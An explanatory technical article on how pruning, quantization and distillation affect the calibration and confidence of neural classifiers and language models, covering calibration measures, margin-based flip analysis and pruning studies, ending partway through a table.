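# Calibration and confidence of pruned, quantized and distilled models

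## What are calibration and model compression?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If an image classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when people use a model's confidence to decide which of its answers to act on. For example, a hospital might let software sort scans unaided when its confidence is above 95% and send the rest to a doctor. If the software is overconfident, it will make more mistakes on the scans it sorts alone than the hospital expects.

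Model compression means turning a large network into one that needs less memory or computation, so that it fits on a phone or answers faster. The common methods are pruning, which removes some of the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Developers mostly judge the result by its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, whatever probabilities the model gives them, so a compressed model can keep its accuracy while its calibration gets worse or better.

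### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. The margin, the gap between the top two logits, is 1. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doubles the margin and raises the confidence to 0.87 but doesn't change the answer. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number therefore changes confidence without changing accuracy. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, does this by dividing all logits by one fitted number.

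### Perfect calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the ideal as a conditional probability, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A calibrated model should be right on 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and most exact values appear once or never. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. The diagram does not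 show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from only a few inputs.

Perfect calibration does not make a model useful. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common groups, where an event happens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. A model that outputs 0.5 for everybody is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time overall, but it cannot tell the groups apart. Researchers therefore use several measures, each of which leaves something out.

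### The measures, on one example

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

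Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. To show direction, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) added a signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.78 − 0.71 = +0.07, so the model is overconfident overall. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap. If the model had got 30 of the 40 answers in the lower bin right, the ECE would have risen to 0.15 while the signed gap fell to +0.03.

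ECE also depends on the bins. If one wide bin covered all 100 predictions, the same model would have an ECE of 0.07, because overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel inside it. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation and notes that networks tend to give most answers at high confidence, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins determine most of the score. Narrow bins hold fewer predictions, which makes chance deviations larger, and ECE counts these as miscalibration because it takes absolute values. For example, 20 answers given at a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 usually won't include exactly 16 correct ones. With 20 such predictions per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the usual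 estimator was most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

Those errors can reverse a conclusion. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) plotted ECE against classification error for one family of image models and found a nearly straight line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down. The same reversal can occur when comparing an original model with its compressed version, because the amount by which chance inflates ECE depends on accuracy, and compression usually changes accuracy. ECE values from different papers are also not directly comparable, because papers bin differently. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins, while Michael and colleagues used ten plus an extra one for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0.

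Adaptive calibration error (ACE) sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues found that rankings of recalibration methods then depended less on the number of bins. Their ACE also covers the probabilities for every class, class by class, whereas ECE uses only the top answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) separates a top-answer version from an all-classes version, and papers on compression do not always state which they use. The difference can be large. One recalibration method that Nixon and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 but the class-by-class error only from 0.224 to 0.181.

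The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be computed without bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. NLL is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Both mix calibration with accuracy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split such scores into miscalibration, the information lost when a model reduces its input to a score, and noise that no model could remove. In the example, with each answer scored as right or wrong, the Brier score is 0.218, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.0145. A more accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score but worse calibration than a less accurate one. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) attributes the same weakness to NLL. Minderer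 and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the part of each score that classification error predicted.

The AUROC of confidence is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends on how confidence ranks the answers, regardless of its level. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which three answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and only the last is wrong, so the AUROC is 1. Confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would also give 1. AUROC also depends on which answers a model gets wrong, and compression changes that set, so two models' values refer to different mistakes.

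The table shows all the measures for the example and for the same 100 answers with the confidences changed to 0.75 and 0.65 to match how often the model is right.

| Measure | Confidences 0.9 and 0.6 | Confidences 0.75 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 |
| Signed gap | +0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| NLL | 0.654 | 0.596 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.56 | 0.56 |

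The correction makes calibration perfect but leaves the ranking as poor as before. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado proved that, in general, an adjustment that keeps the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from ties. If compression only shifts a model's confidence, such an adjustment can undo the damage, but adjusting the scores cannot restore the model's ability to tell inputs apart where compression has weakened it.

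### Reading confidence from a language model

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each step, so researchers have to choose what to count as its confidence in an answer.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can take the probabilities of the option letters A, B, C and D at the answer position and rescale them to add up to one. The results behave like a classifier's output. For free text, they can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens to get the sequence likelihood. This shrinks with length (ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35), so many researchers average over the tokens. An answer's probability is also split among its possible wordings, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

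Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over options or next tokens. Two predictions can have the same confidence but different entropy. If the top option has probability 0.6, for example, the entropy is 0.97 bits when one other option holds the remaining 0.4 and 1.60 bits when three others share it equally. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so it has to be converted into one before it can be used to compute ECE.

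Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. It requires only the text of the reply, whereas the other readings need the model's logits. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in access to sort methods into closed-box and open-box. Another closed-box signal is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates both signals by AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement can change only in coarse steps set by the number of samples.

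Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models to state their confidence on six question sets. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct, but the gap changed with difficulty. One set asked the models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest of these questions, the models stated 34.2% on average where life tables gave 9.6%, while on easy science and reading tests nearly all were underconfident. More recent models are better calibrated on at least one task. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models in a June 2026 group stated more confidence than their accuracy warranted, by as much as 29 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick, while the stated confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was within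 0.1 points of its accuracy. A language model's calibration depends on the test set and on how confidence is measured, so a finding about option probabilities after quantization may not hold for the percentages that the same model writes out.

### How well calibrated the originals are

A model already has some calibration error before it is compressed. The usual reference for this is a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared the five-layer LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. In further experiments, ECE grew with depth and width and fell with stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small.

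They also described how the overconfidence could arise. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can lower the NLL on those images only by raising confidence. On CIFAR-100, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its test NLL rose. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown a cause, but the pattern fits a network that becomes better at choosing labels and worse at giving probabilities.

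That finding describes current networks less well. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding filters of earlier image networks. Within most families, the larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues read this as a break with the trend of 2021, but their main comparison covers only six models, and the Vision Transformer is well calibrated in both studies. Together, the three papers support the conclusion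 that the size and direction of the error depend on the architecture and the training, so it isn't safe to assume that a modern network is overconfident before compressing it.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, which are assumed to contribute least to the output. Other methods estimate how much the output would change without each weight. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Scattered zeros save storage but speed up computation only with suitable software or hardware, so some methods remove whole filters or layers instead. With image classifiers, researchers usually retrain the remaining weights, often over several rounds of pruning and retraining. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers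 commonly prune once, using a small sample of text to choose which weights to remove. Retraining also changes confidence, so measurements on a pruned and retrained network combine the effects of both steps.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Four bits can represent 16 values. If those run from −1 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25. A model with 7.6 billion weights needs about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and under 4 gigabytes at 4 bits; *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists one of this size that takes about 4.5 GiB of graphics memory in 4-bit form. Developers can also round the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without retraining it, using at most a sample of data to set the range of values. Quantization-aware training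 simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's probabilities hold more information than a label does. The label for a photograph of a wolf is just "wolf", while the teacher may give 0.7 to wolf, 0.25 to husky and almost nothing to teapot. A language model student can learn from the teacher's probabilities at every token, or only from text the teacher has written, without receiving the probabilities. Unlike a pruned or quantized model, which keeps an altered version of the original's weights, a student normally learns only from the teacher's outputs. Developers also combine the methods, for example by quantizing a student.

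### Truth and fidelity

A compressed model can be judged by its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often its answers are right, or by its fidelity, which is how closely its probabilities match the original model's on the same inputs. Measures of fidelity include the share of flips, which are inputs where the top answer changes, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

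One compressed model can be more faithful to the original than another but less well calibrated. Suppose the original has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80. One compressed version has a confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80, and its outputs are close to the original's on every input. Another has a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.79. The first is more faithful and inherits nearly all of the overconfidence, while the second is much better calibrated because it departs from the original. With an underconfident original such as ConvNeXt, a method that raised confidence a little relative to accuracy would also improve calibration while reducing fidelity. Fidelity fully determines calibration only for an exact copy, which has the same calibration error as the original.

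Equal accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly may, after compression, get 50 of those wrong and 50 others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but at least 100 answers have changed. Fidelity matters most to someone who swaps a compressed model into a system whose thresholds were chosen for the old model's confidences. Someone who deploys a small model afresh has more reason to care how well its outputs match the truth. Measuring fidelity only requires running both models on unlabelled inputs, while measuring calibration requires enough labelled inputs to fill the bins.

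## How does compression change a model's confidence?

Pruning and quantization change a network's weights, which changes its logits. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If rounding changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.25, an input of 2 adds 0.5 to the sum instead of 0.6. If pruning removes a weight of 0.05, the same input adds nothing instead of 0.1. Thousands of these errors partly cancel and partly accumulate through the layers, and by the last layer every logit has moved a little. The change in confidence depends on how the logits move relative to one another and how far apart they were before. This explanation doesn't apply to distillation, because the student model has its own weights.

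### The same shift matters less at high confidence

With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$:

$$p = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

The second formula shows how sensitive confidence is to small changes in the margin. The sensitivity is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.018 at a confidence of 0.982, roughly 14 times less. Increasing the margin by 0.5 therefore raises a confidence of 0.50 to 0.62, but a confidence of 0.982 only to 0.989. The smaller increase still matters to someone who acts only on very confident answers, because the implied chance of error falls from 1.8% to 1.1%.

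With more than two classes, confidence depends on the gap between the top logit and every other logit, not just the second-highest. If $\Delta_v$ is the gap to the logit of another class $v$, the confidence is $p = 1/(1 + \sum_v e^{-\Delta_v})$. A gap of 2 to every other logit gives a confidence of 0.88 when there is one other class and 0.42 when there are ten.

### When the answer flips

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give two conditions in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. Let $\delta_1$ be the change in the logit of the original top class and $\delta_2$ the change in the logit of the runner-up.

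- The top two classes swap places if $\delta_2 - \delta_1 > m$.
- The top answer cannot flip if every logit moves by less than $m/2$.

The second condition holds because the top logit falls by less than half the margin, while every other logit starts at least a full margin below it and rises by less than half the margin. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) applies the same bound to the margin of the correct class.

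If every logit changes by less than half the margin between the top two, the answer stays the same, but larger changes don't always flip it. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a margin of 1. If the top logit falls by 0.6 and the runner-up rises by 0.6, they become 1.4 and 1.6 and the answer flips. If all three rise by 3, every probability stays the same. The answer can also flip because a third class overtakes the top two. If the logits become 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, the third class wins even though the original winner is still ahead of the original runner-up.

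Compressed models seldom choose a token that the original model ranked third or lower. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that swaps between the original top two tokens made up a median of 87% of flips under light to moderate compression. Felicio also proved a version of the flip condition for probabilities. When the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the answer can flip only if the compressed model moves at least 0.15 of probability, half the gap, from some options to others. This held for all 2.76 million flips Felicio checked.

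Confidence can also change a great deal even when the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization and 0.95 and 0.05 after it. The margin between their log-probabilities rises from 0.04 to 2.94.

### What noise does to a calibrated model

As a hypothetical example, suppose a two-class model is perfectly calibrated, and compression adds either +1 or −1 to each margin with equal probability, regardless of the true answer.

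At a margin of 0, the original model gives each class a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time. The compressed model's margin is +1 or −1, so it picks one class with a confidence of 0.73. It is still right only half the time, because the noise carries no information about the true answer. At a margin of 4, the original model's confidence is 0.982. The compressed model's margin is 3 or 5, so its confidence is 0.953 or 0.993, with a mean of 0.973. No answer flips, so accuracy stays at 98.2%.

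| Original margin | Original confidence and accuracy | Mean confidence after noise | Accuracy after noise | Signed gap after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 | +0.231 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.500 | +0.220 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.881 | −0.039 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.982 | −0.009 |

The same noise makes the model overconfident near the decision boundary and underconfident far from it. Far from the boundary, confidence levels off as the margin grows, so lowering the margin by 1 reduces confidence more than raising it by 1 increases it. Near the boundary, noise can push the margin below zero. The model then switches to the other class, and its confidence in that class grows as the margin falls further.

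The overall effect on a test set depends on how many of its inputs lie near the boundary. If 10% of inputs had a margin of 0 and the rest a margin of 4, the toy model would be overconfident by 0.015 on average. If only 2% had a margin of 0, it would be underconfident by 0.004. The two effects cancel at about 4%. The share of inputs near the boundary varies widely between real test sets. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among several named options, and found margins below 1 on 4% of questions like those in its training data and on 59% of public benchmark questions.

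The signed gap also understates the miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At a margin of 4, half of the answers now have a confidence of 0.953 and the other half 0.993, although both halves are right 98.2% of the time. The signed gap is −0.009, but the ECE would be 0.020 if the two halves were in separate bins.

All of this assumes that the original model is calibrated. If it had been right on only 90% of the answers it gave with 0.982 confidence, the same noise would have cut its overconfidence from 0.082 to 0.073. Mild compression can therefore make an overconfident classifier with few inputs near the boundary slightly better calibrated, even though it adds no information about the right answers.

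### How closely real compression resembles noise

Felicio compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals, token by token on the same text. The changes included rounding, several kinds of pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Where the original model's top-two margin (the gap between its two highest-scoring tokens) was below 1, compression lowered it about as often as it raised it, and the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%. For the same overall change in the output distribution, the compression methods moved this margin 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as random noise did, with layer removal among the methods at the low end. This supports treating pruning and rounding as the same kind of disturbance when the margin is small, even though they alter the weights differently.

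If shifts are symmetric and small, a simple count gives the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, \rho(0) \, \mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the share of tokens per unit of margin close to zero, and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ is the average size of the margin shift. The factor of ½ is there because only a shift towards the boundary can cause a flip. If 10% of tokens per unit of margin lie near zero and the average shift is 0.4, about 2% of answers will flip. On the five text sets Felicio used, the measured rate was typically 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate.

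Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested a version for individual decisions. They quantized reward models, which score a language model's responses so that a developer can choose the better one. The margin is the difference between two responses' scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

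where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$, the chance is 50% at a margin of 0, 16% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and about 0.003% at 4. Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred at margins below $2s$.

The margin is a good guide to which decisions will flip, but the formula gives only a rough estimate of how many. It predicted more flips than occurred in all 30 cases, typically by 20% to 45%. It also failed for some ordinary language models that Shewale and colleagues used as judges by comparing the logits for the verdicts "A" and "B". For the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, under one rounding method, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, many at margins of three to five noise units. On the reward models, a flip rate measured on 200 examples predicted the rate on other examples of the same kind with an average error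 of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula.

### Noise and a change of scale

Compression can also multiply all the logits by roughly the same factor. If the factor is 0.75, a margin of 4 becomes 3 and confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, while a margin of 1 becomes 0.75 and confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.68. Confidences above 0.5 all fall when the factor is below 1 and rise when it is above 1, but no answer flips. Temperature scaling can reverse this change exactly, but it cannot undo noise, which raises some margins, lowers others and flips some answers.

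Khan and Tiwari separated the two effects by plotting each of Laya's margins after compression against its value before compression and fitting a straight line. A slope below 1 means that the margins shrank proportionally. The offset is a shift common to all margins, and the scatter around the line is noise.

| Change to Laya | Slope | Offset | Scatter (standard deviation) | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
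| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |
| Setting 30% of weights to zero | 0.97 | −0.61 | 1.80 | 7.6% |
| Deleting the top 8 of 28 layers | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% |

Rounding and zeroing weights produced mostly noise, along with a downward shift that a single scale factor cannot reverse. Deleting layers was close to a pure change of scale. With eight layers deleted, Laya's mean confidence on familiar kinds of question fell from 94% to 36%, although only 2.5% of its answers to them changed. Deleting six layers raised the ECE from 5.9% to 39.2%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 3.6%. The straight line overestimated how many answers the deletions would flip, so deleting layers isn't an exact rescaling either.

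Margins do shrink after rounding in other models. Wu and colleagues proposed, based on 16 language models, that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion. Khan and Tiwari tested this in Laya and did not find it. Shewale and colleagues found that the shrinkage depends on the quantizer and the model's size. Plain rounding to 4 bits shrank margins by 41% in their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 3% in an 8-billion-parameter model. With NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, the changes ranged from a 9% decrease to a 5% increase. Adding shrinkage and an offset to the noise formula improved predictions on new examples in only 17 of the 30 cases. *HiFA4* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization lowered a language model's top-two margins on two question sets, even among questions that it answered correctly both before and after.

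Noise alone can shrink the margin between the top two logits when there are many classes. For example, suppose 100 classes all have logits 8 below the top one, and compression adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. No logit rises on average, but the largest increase among the 100 is about 2.5, so the margin falls from 8 to about 5.5. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, attribute their measurements to this effect. They studied language models that fill in many masked words in parallel and finalize a word once its confidence reaches 0.9. In one model with 4-bit weights and activations, the margin shrank by 26% while the spread of all the logits stayed the same. More words then missed the threshold, and the model needed up to 13% more computation steps per response. When a word met the threshold in the original model but not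 in the quantized one, both models still ranked the same word first 97.9% of the time.

This result is compatible with Felicio's finding that margins move up as often as down, because Felicio measured only margins below 1. A 25% contraction reduces a margin of 0.4 by 0.1, which noise easily hides, but it reduces a margin of 6 by 1.5. Xu and colleagues found that the contraction varied with position and confidence, so dividing by a single constant does not reverse it exactly.

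Vision-language models, which match images to text, multiply their similarity scores by a separate learned scale. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that post-training quantization generally left this scale mismatched with the new scores, and that quantizing the text half of the model as well made the mismatch worse.

### Does overconfidence protect accuracy?

Confidence before compression may also affect how much accuracy survives. In their NeurIPS workshop paper *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) studied why image classifiers often keep their accuracy after quantization even though many of their answers change. They tested four convolutional networks, ResNet20 and ResNet56 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones) on ImageNet. They quantized the trained networks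 without retraining, keeping activations at 8 bits and reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4 to increase the noise in steps. At each step they counted the images whose answers changed, recorded the original network's confidence on each, and compared the count with the rise in the error rate.

Low-confidence answers changed first. While these made up most of the changes, the error rate rose by only a small fraction of the share of answers that changed. With fewer bits, high-confidence answers began to change too, and the error rate rose faster. ResNet20 behaved much like ResNet56. MobileNetV2 lost accuracy sooner than ResNet50 but followed the same pattern.

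Their explanation is that low-confidence answers have small margins, so noise changes them more easily, but they are also less accurate, so changing them reduces accuracy less. An answer with a 40% true chance of being right is probably already wrong, and changing a wrong answer either corrects it or produces another wrong answer.

From this they inferred that overconfidence could protect accuracy. Suppose a two-class model gives an answer at 0.8 confidence. If the model is calibrated, a flip replaces an answer that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 20% of the time, so expected accuracy on that answer falls by 0.6. If the model is overconfident and its answers at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, a flip lowers expected accuracy by 0.2. The overconfident model's answers that are right 80% of the time would have a confidence above 0.8, and so a larger margin against the same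 noise. Better calibration might then make a network's accuracy more fragile under quantization, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

Later work supports both steps of the explanation. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models that answer fixed-choice questions. For Clef-flash, the original's confidence was below 70% on 16.3% of questions, and those questions contained 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the version. One 4-bit version still flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence. In Laya, the original margin separated flipped from unflipped answers with an AUROC of 0.99 at 8 bits, 0.91 at 4 bits and 0.78 at 3 bits, which matches the finding by Xia and colleagues that stronger noise also flips more confident answers.

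Khan and Tiwari also measured how flips affect accuracy where a model is unsure. They used 800 public benchmark questions, of which Laya answered 37% correctly. Rounding to 4 bits changed 171 answers, of which 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another.

The evidence that overconfidence protects a network is much weaker. It rests mainly on a comparison of ResNet56, which was very overconfident, with ResNet50, which was better calibrated. When answers with confidences between 0.5 and 1 changed, the error rate rose more per change in ResNet50 than in ResNet56. But the two networks also differ in architecture, training data and number of classes, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the noise differs between them, so they are hard to compare directly. The study did not test whether changing a network's calibration changes its robustness.

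A confident answer isn't necessarily hard to flip. Doubling the logits of both a network and its compressed copy raises their confidence, but it doubles the noise along with the margins. Felicio points out that dividing both models' logits by the same number leaves every flip unchanged. Xia and colleagues likewise exclude temperature scaling from their dilemma, because it changes confidence after training. Overconfidence can therefore protect accuracy only if the training that causes it also widens the margins relative to the noise. The ratio of margin to noise did matter in the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested. The share of decisions with margins below $2s$ had a correlation of 0.96 with flips, compared with 0.78 for the noise level alone.

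To test directly whether better calibration makes accuracy more fragile, one could train the same architecture on the same data with and without a method that changes calibration, then quantize both versions identically. Xia and colleagues suggested this experiment and gave label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below full certainty, as one possible method. The later studies by Felicio, Khan and Tiwari, and Shewale and colleagues compressed models as they found them or varied the compression, so they don't settle the question.

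## Do pruned networks become overconfident?

Pruning raises some logits and lowers others, so a pruned network may be more or less confident than its accuracy warrants. Results on image classifiers are mixed. *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* (Lei, Xu et al., 2023) found that sparse networks were more overconfident than dense ones. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (Arora, Irto et al., 2023) found that dense networks were overconfident and pruned ones underconfident. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024) found that pruning mostly improved calibration or left it about the same.

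Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made their networks sparse:

- To prune a finished network, a developer trains the dense network to the end, removes weights or whole filters, and usually trains the rest for a short time at a low learning rate.
- In iterative pruning with retraining, the developer trains the network, removes the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, resets the others to the values they had at or near the start, and trains again. Twenty-seven rounds leave about 0.24% of the weights.
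- In sparse training, the network starts with most of its connections missing and keeps the same number of weights throughout, so a dense version never exists.

Two of the titles mention a lottery because Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a dense network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Iterative pruning is the usual way to find them.

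### Pruning a finished network

Mitra and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks, two common kinds of convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes). They removed individual weights, filters or channels at pruning ratios from 10% to 70%. Then they trained each pruned network for another 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared its ECE with the original's. They repeated each experiment three times and computed ECE with ten bins of equal size.

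Networks with individual weights removed had a lower ECE than the original at every pruning ratio up to 70%. With filter pruning, the ECE was lower than or similar to the original's up to 50%. With channel pruning, the same was true up to 40% in VGG-19 and 50% in ResNet-164. At higher ratios, the ECE did not rise much above the original's.

The pruning ratios are not comparable across methods. In ResNet-110, filter pruning affected only some layers in the first of the network's three stages, so a ratio of 70% removed much less than 70% of the whole network. The 40 extra epochs of training are a bigger problem. Mitra and colleagues describe them only for the pruned networks, so the improvement could come from the pruning, the extra training or both.

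The choice of pruning method can even reverse the result. In 2023, Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues, in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, pruned a VGG-16 classifier that had an accuracy of 71.3% and an ECE of 0.126 on CIFAR-100. They used HRank, which removes the filters whose outputs carry the least distinct information. At 50% compression, it cut the ECE by 35%, to about 0.08, while accuracy fell by 2.14%. At 70% compression, the ECE was 77% below the original's, or about 0.03, but accuracy had dropped much further. The network was well calibrated at that point because its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, but it was not more useful.

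Accuracy fell substantially and ECE rose rapidly from 25% compression onward with L1-norm pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, and with soft filter pruning, which sets filters to zero but lets later training revive them. The calibration error must have been overconfidence by the time accuracy approached zero, because a network that is right 5% of the time can be underconfident by at most 0.05. Mantowsky and colleagues could not explain why HRank behaved differently, and they do not report whether they retrained the pruned networks. They also pruned an object detector by 25% with HRank, which lowered its ECE by nearly 10% and its accuracy by less than 1%.

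### Sparse double descent

Arora and colleagues pruned networks iteratively on training data in which they had shuffled 20% of the labels to produce double descent. In double descent, the test error of a dense network falls as the network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and then falls again. Their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.3% with 128,000 weights, 18.7% with 1.7 million and 13.7% with 23.7 million.

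Zheng He and co-workers reported a matching pattern for pruning in 2022 and called it sparse double descent. As iterative pruning removes weights from a large network, the test error first rises, then falls, often below the original network's error, and rises again when too few weights remain.

The table shows some of the networks from Arora and colleagues, with the version at the minimum of each curve.

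| Network and data | Original weights | Original test error | Weights in best pruned version | Test error of best pruned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 89,400 | 17.6% | 4,908 | 5.9% |
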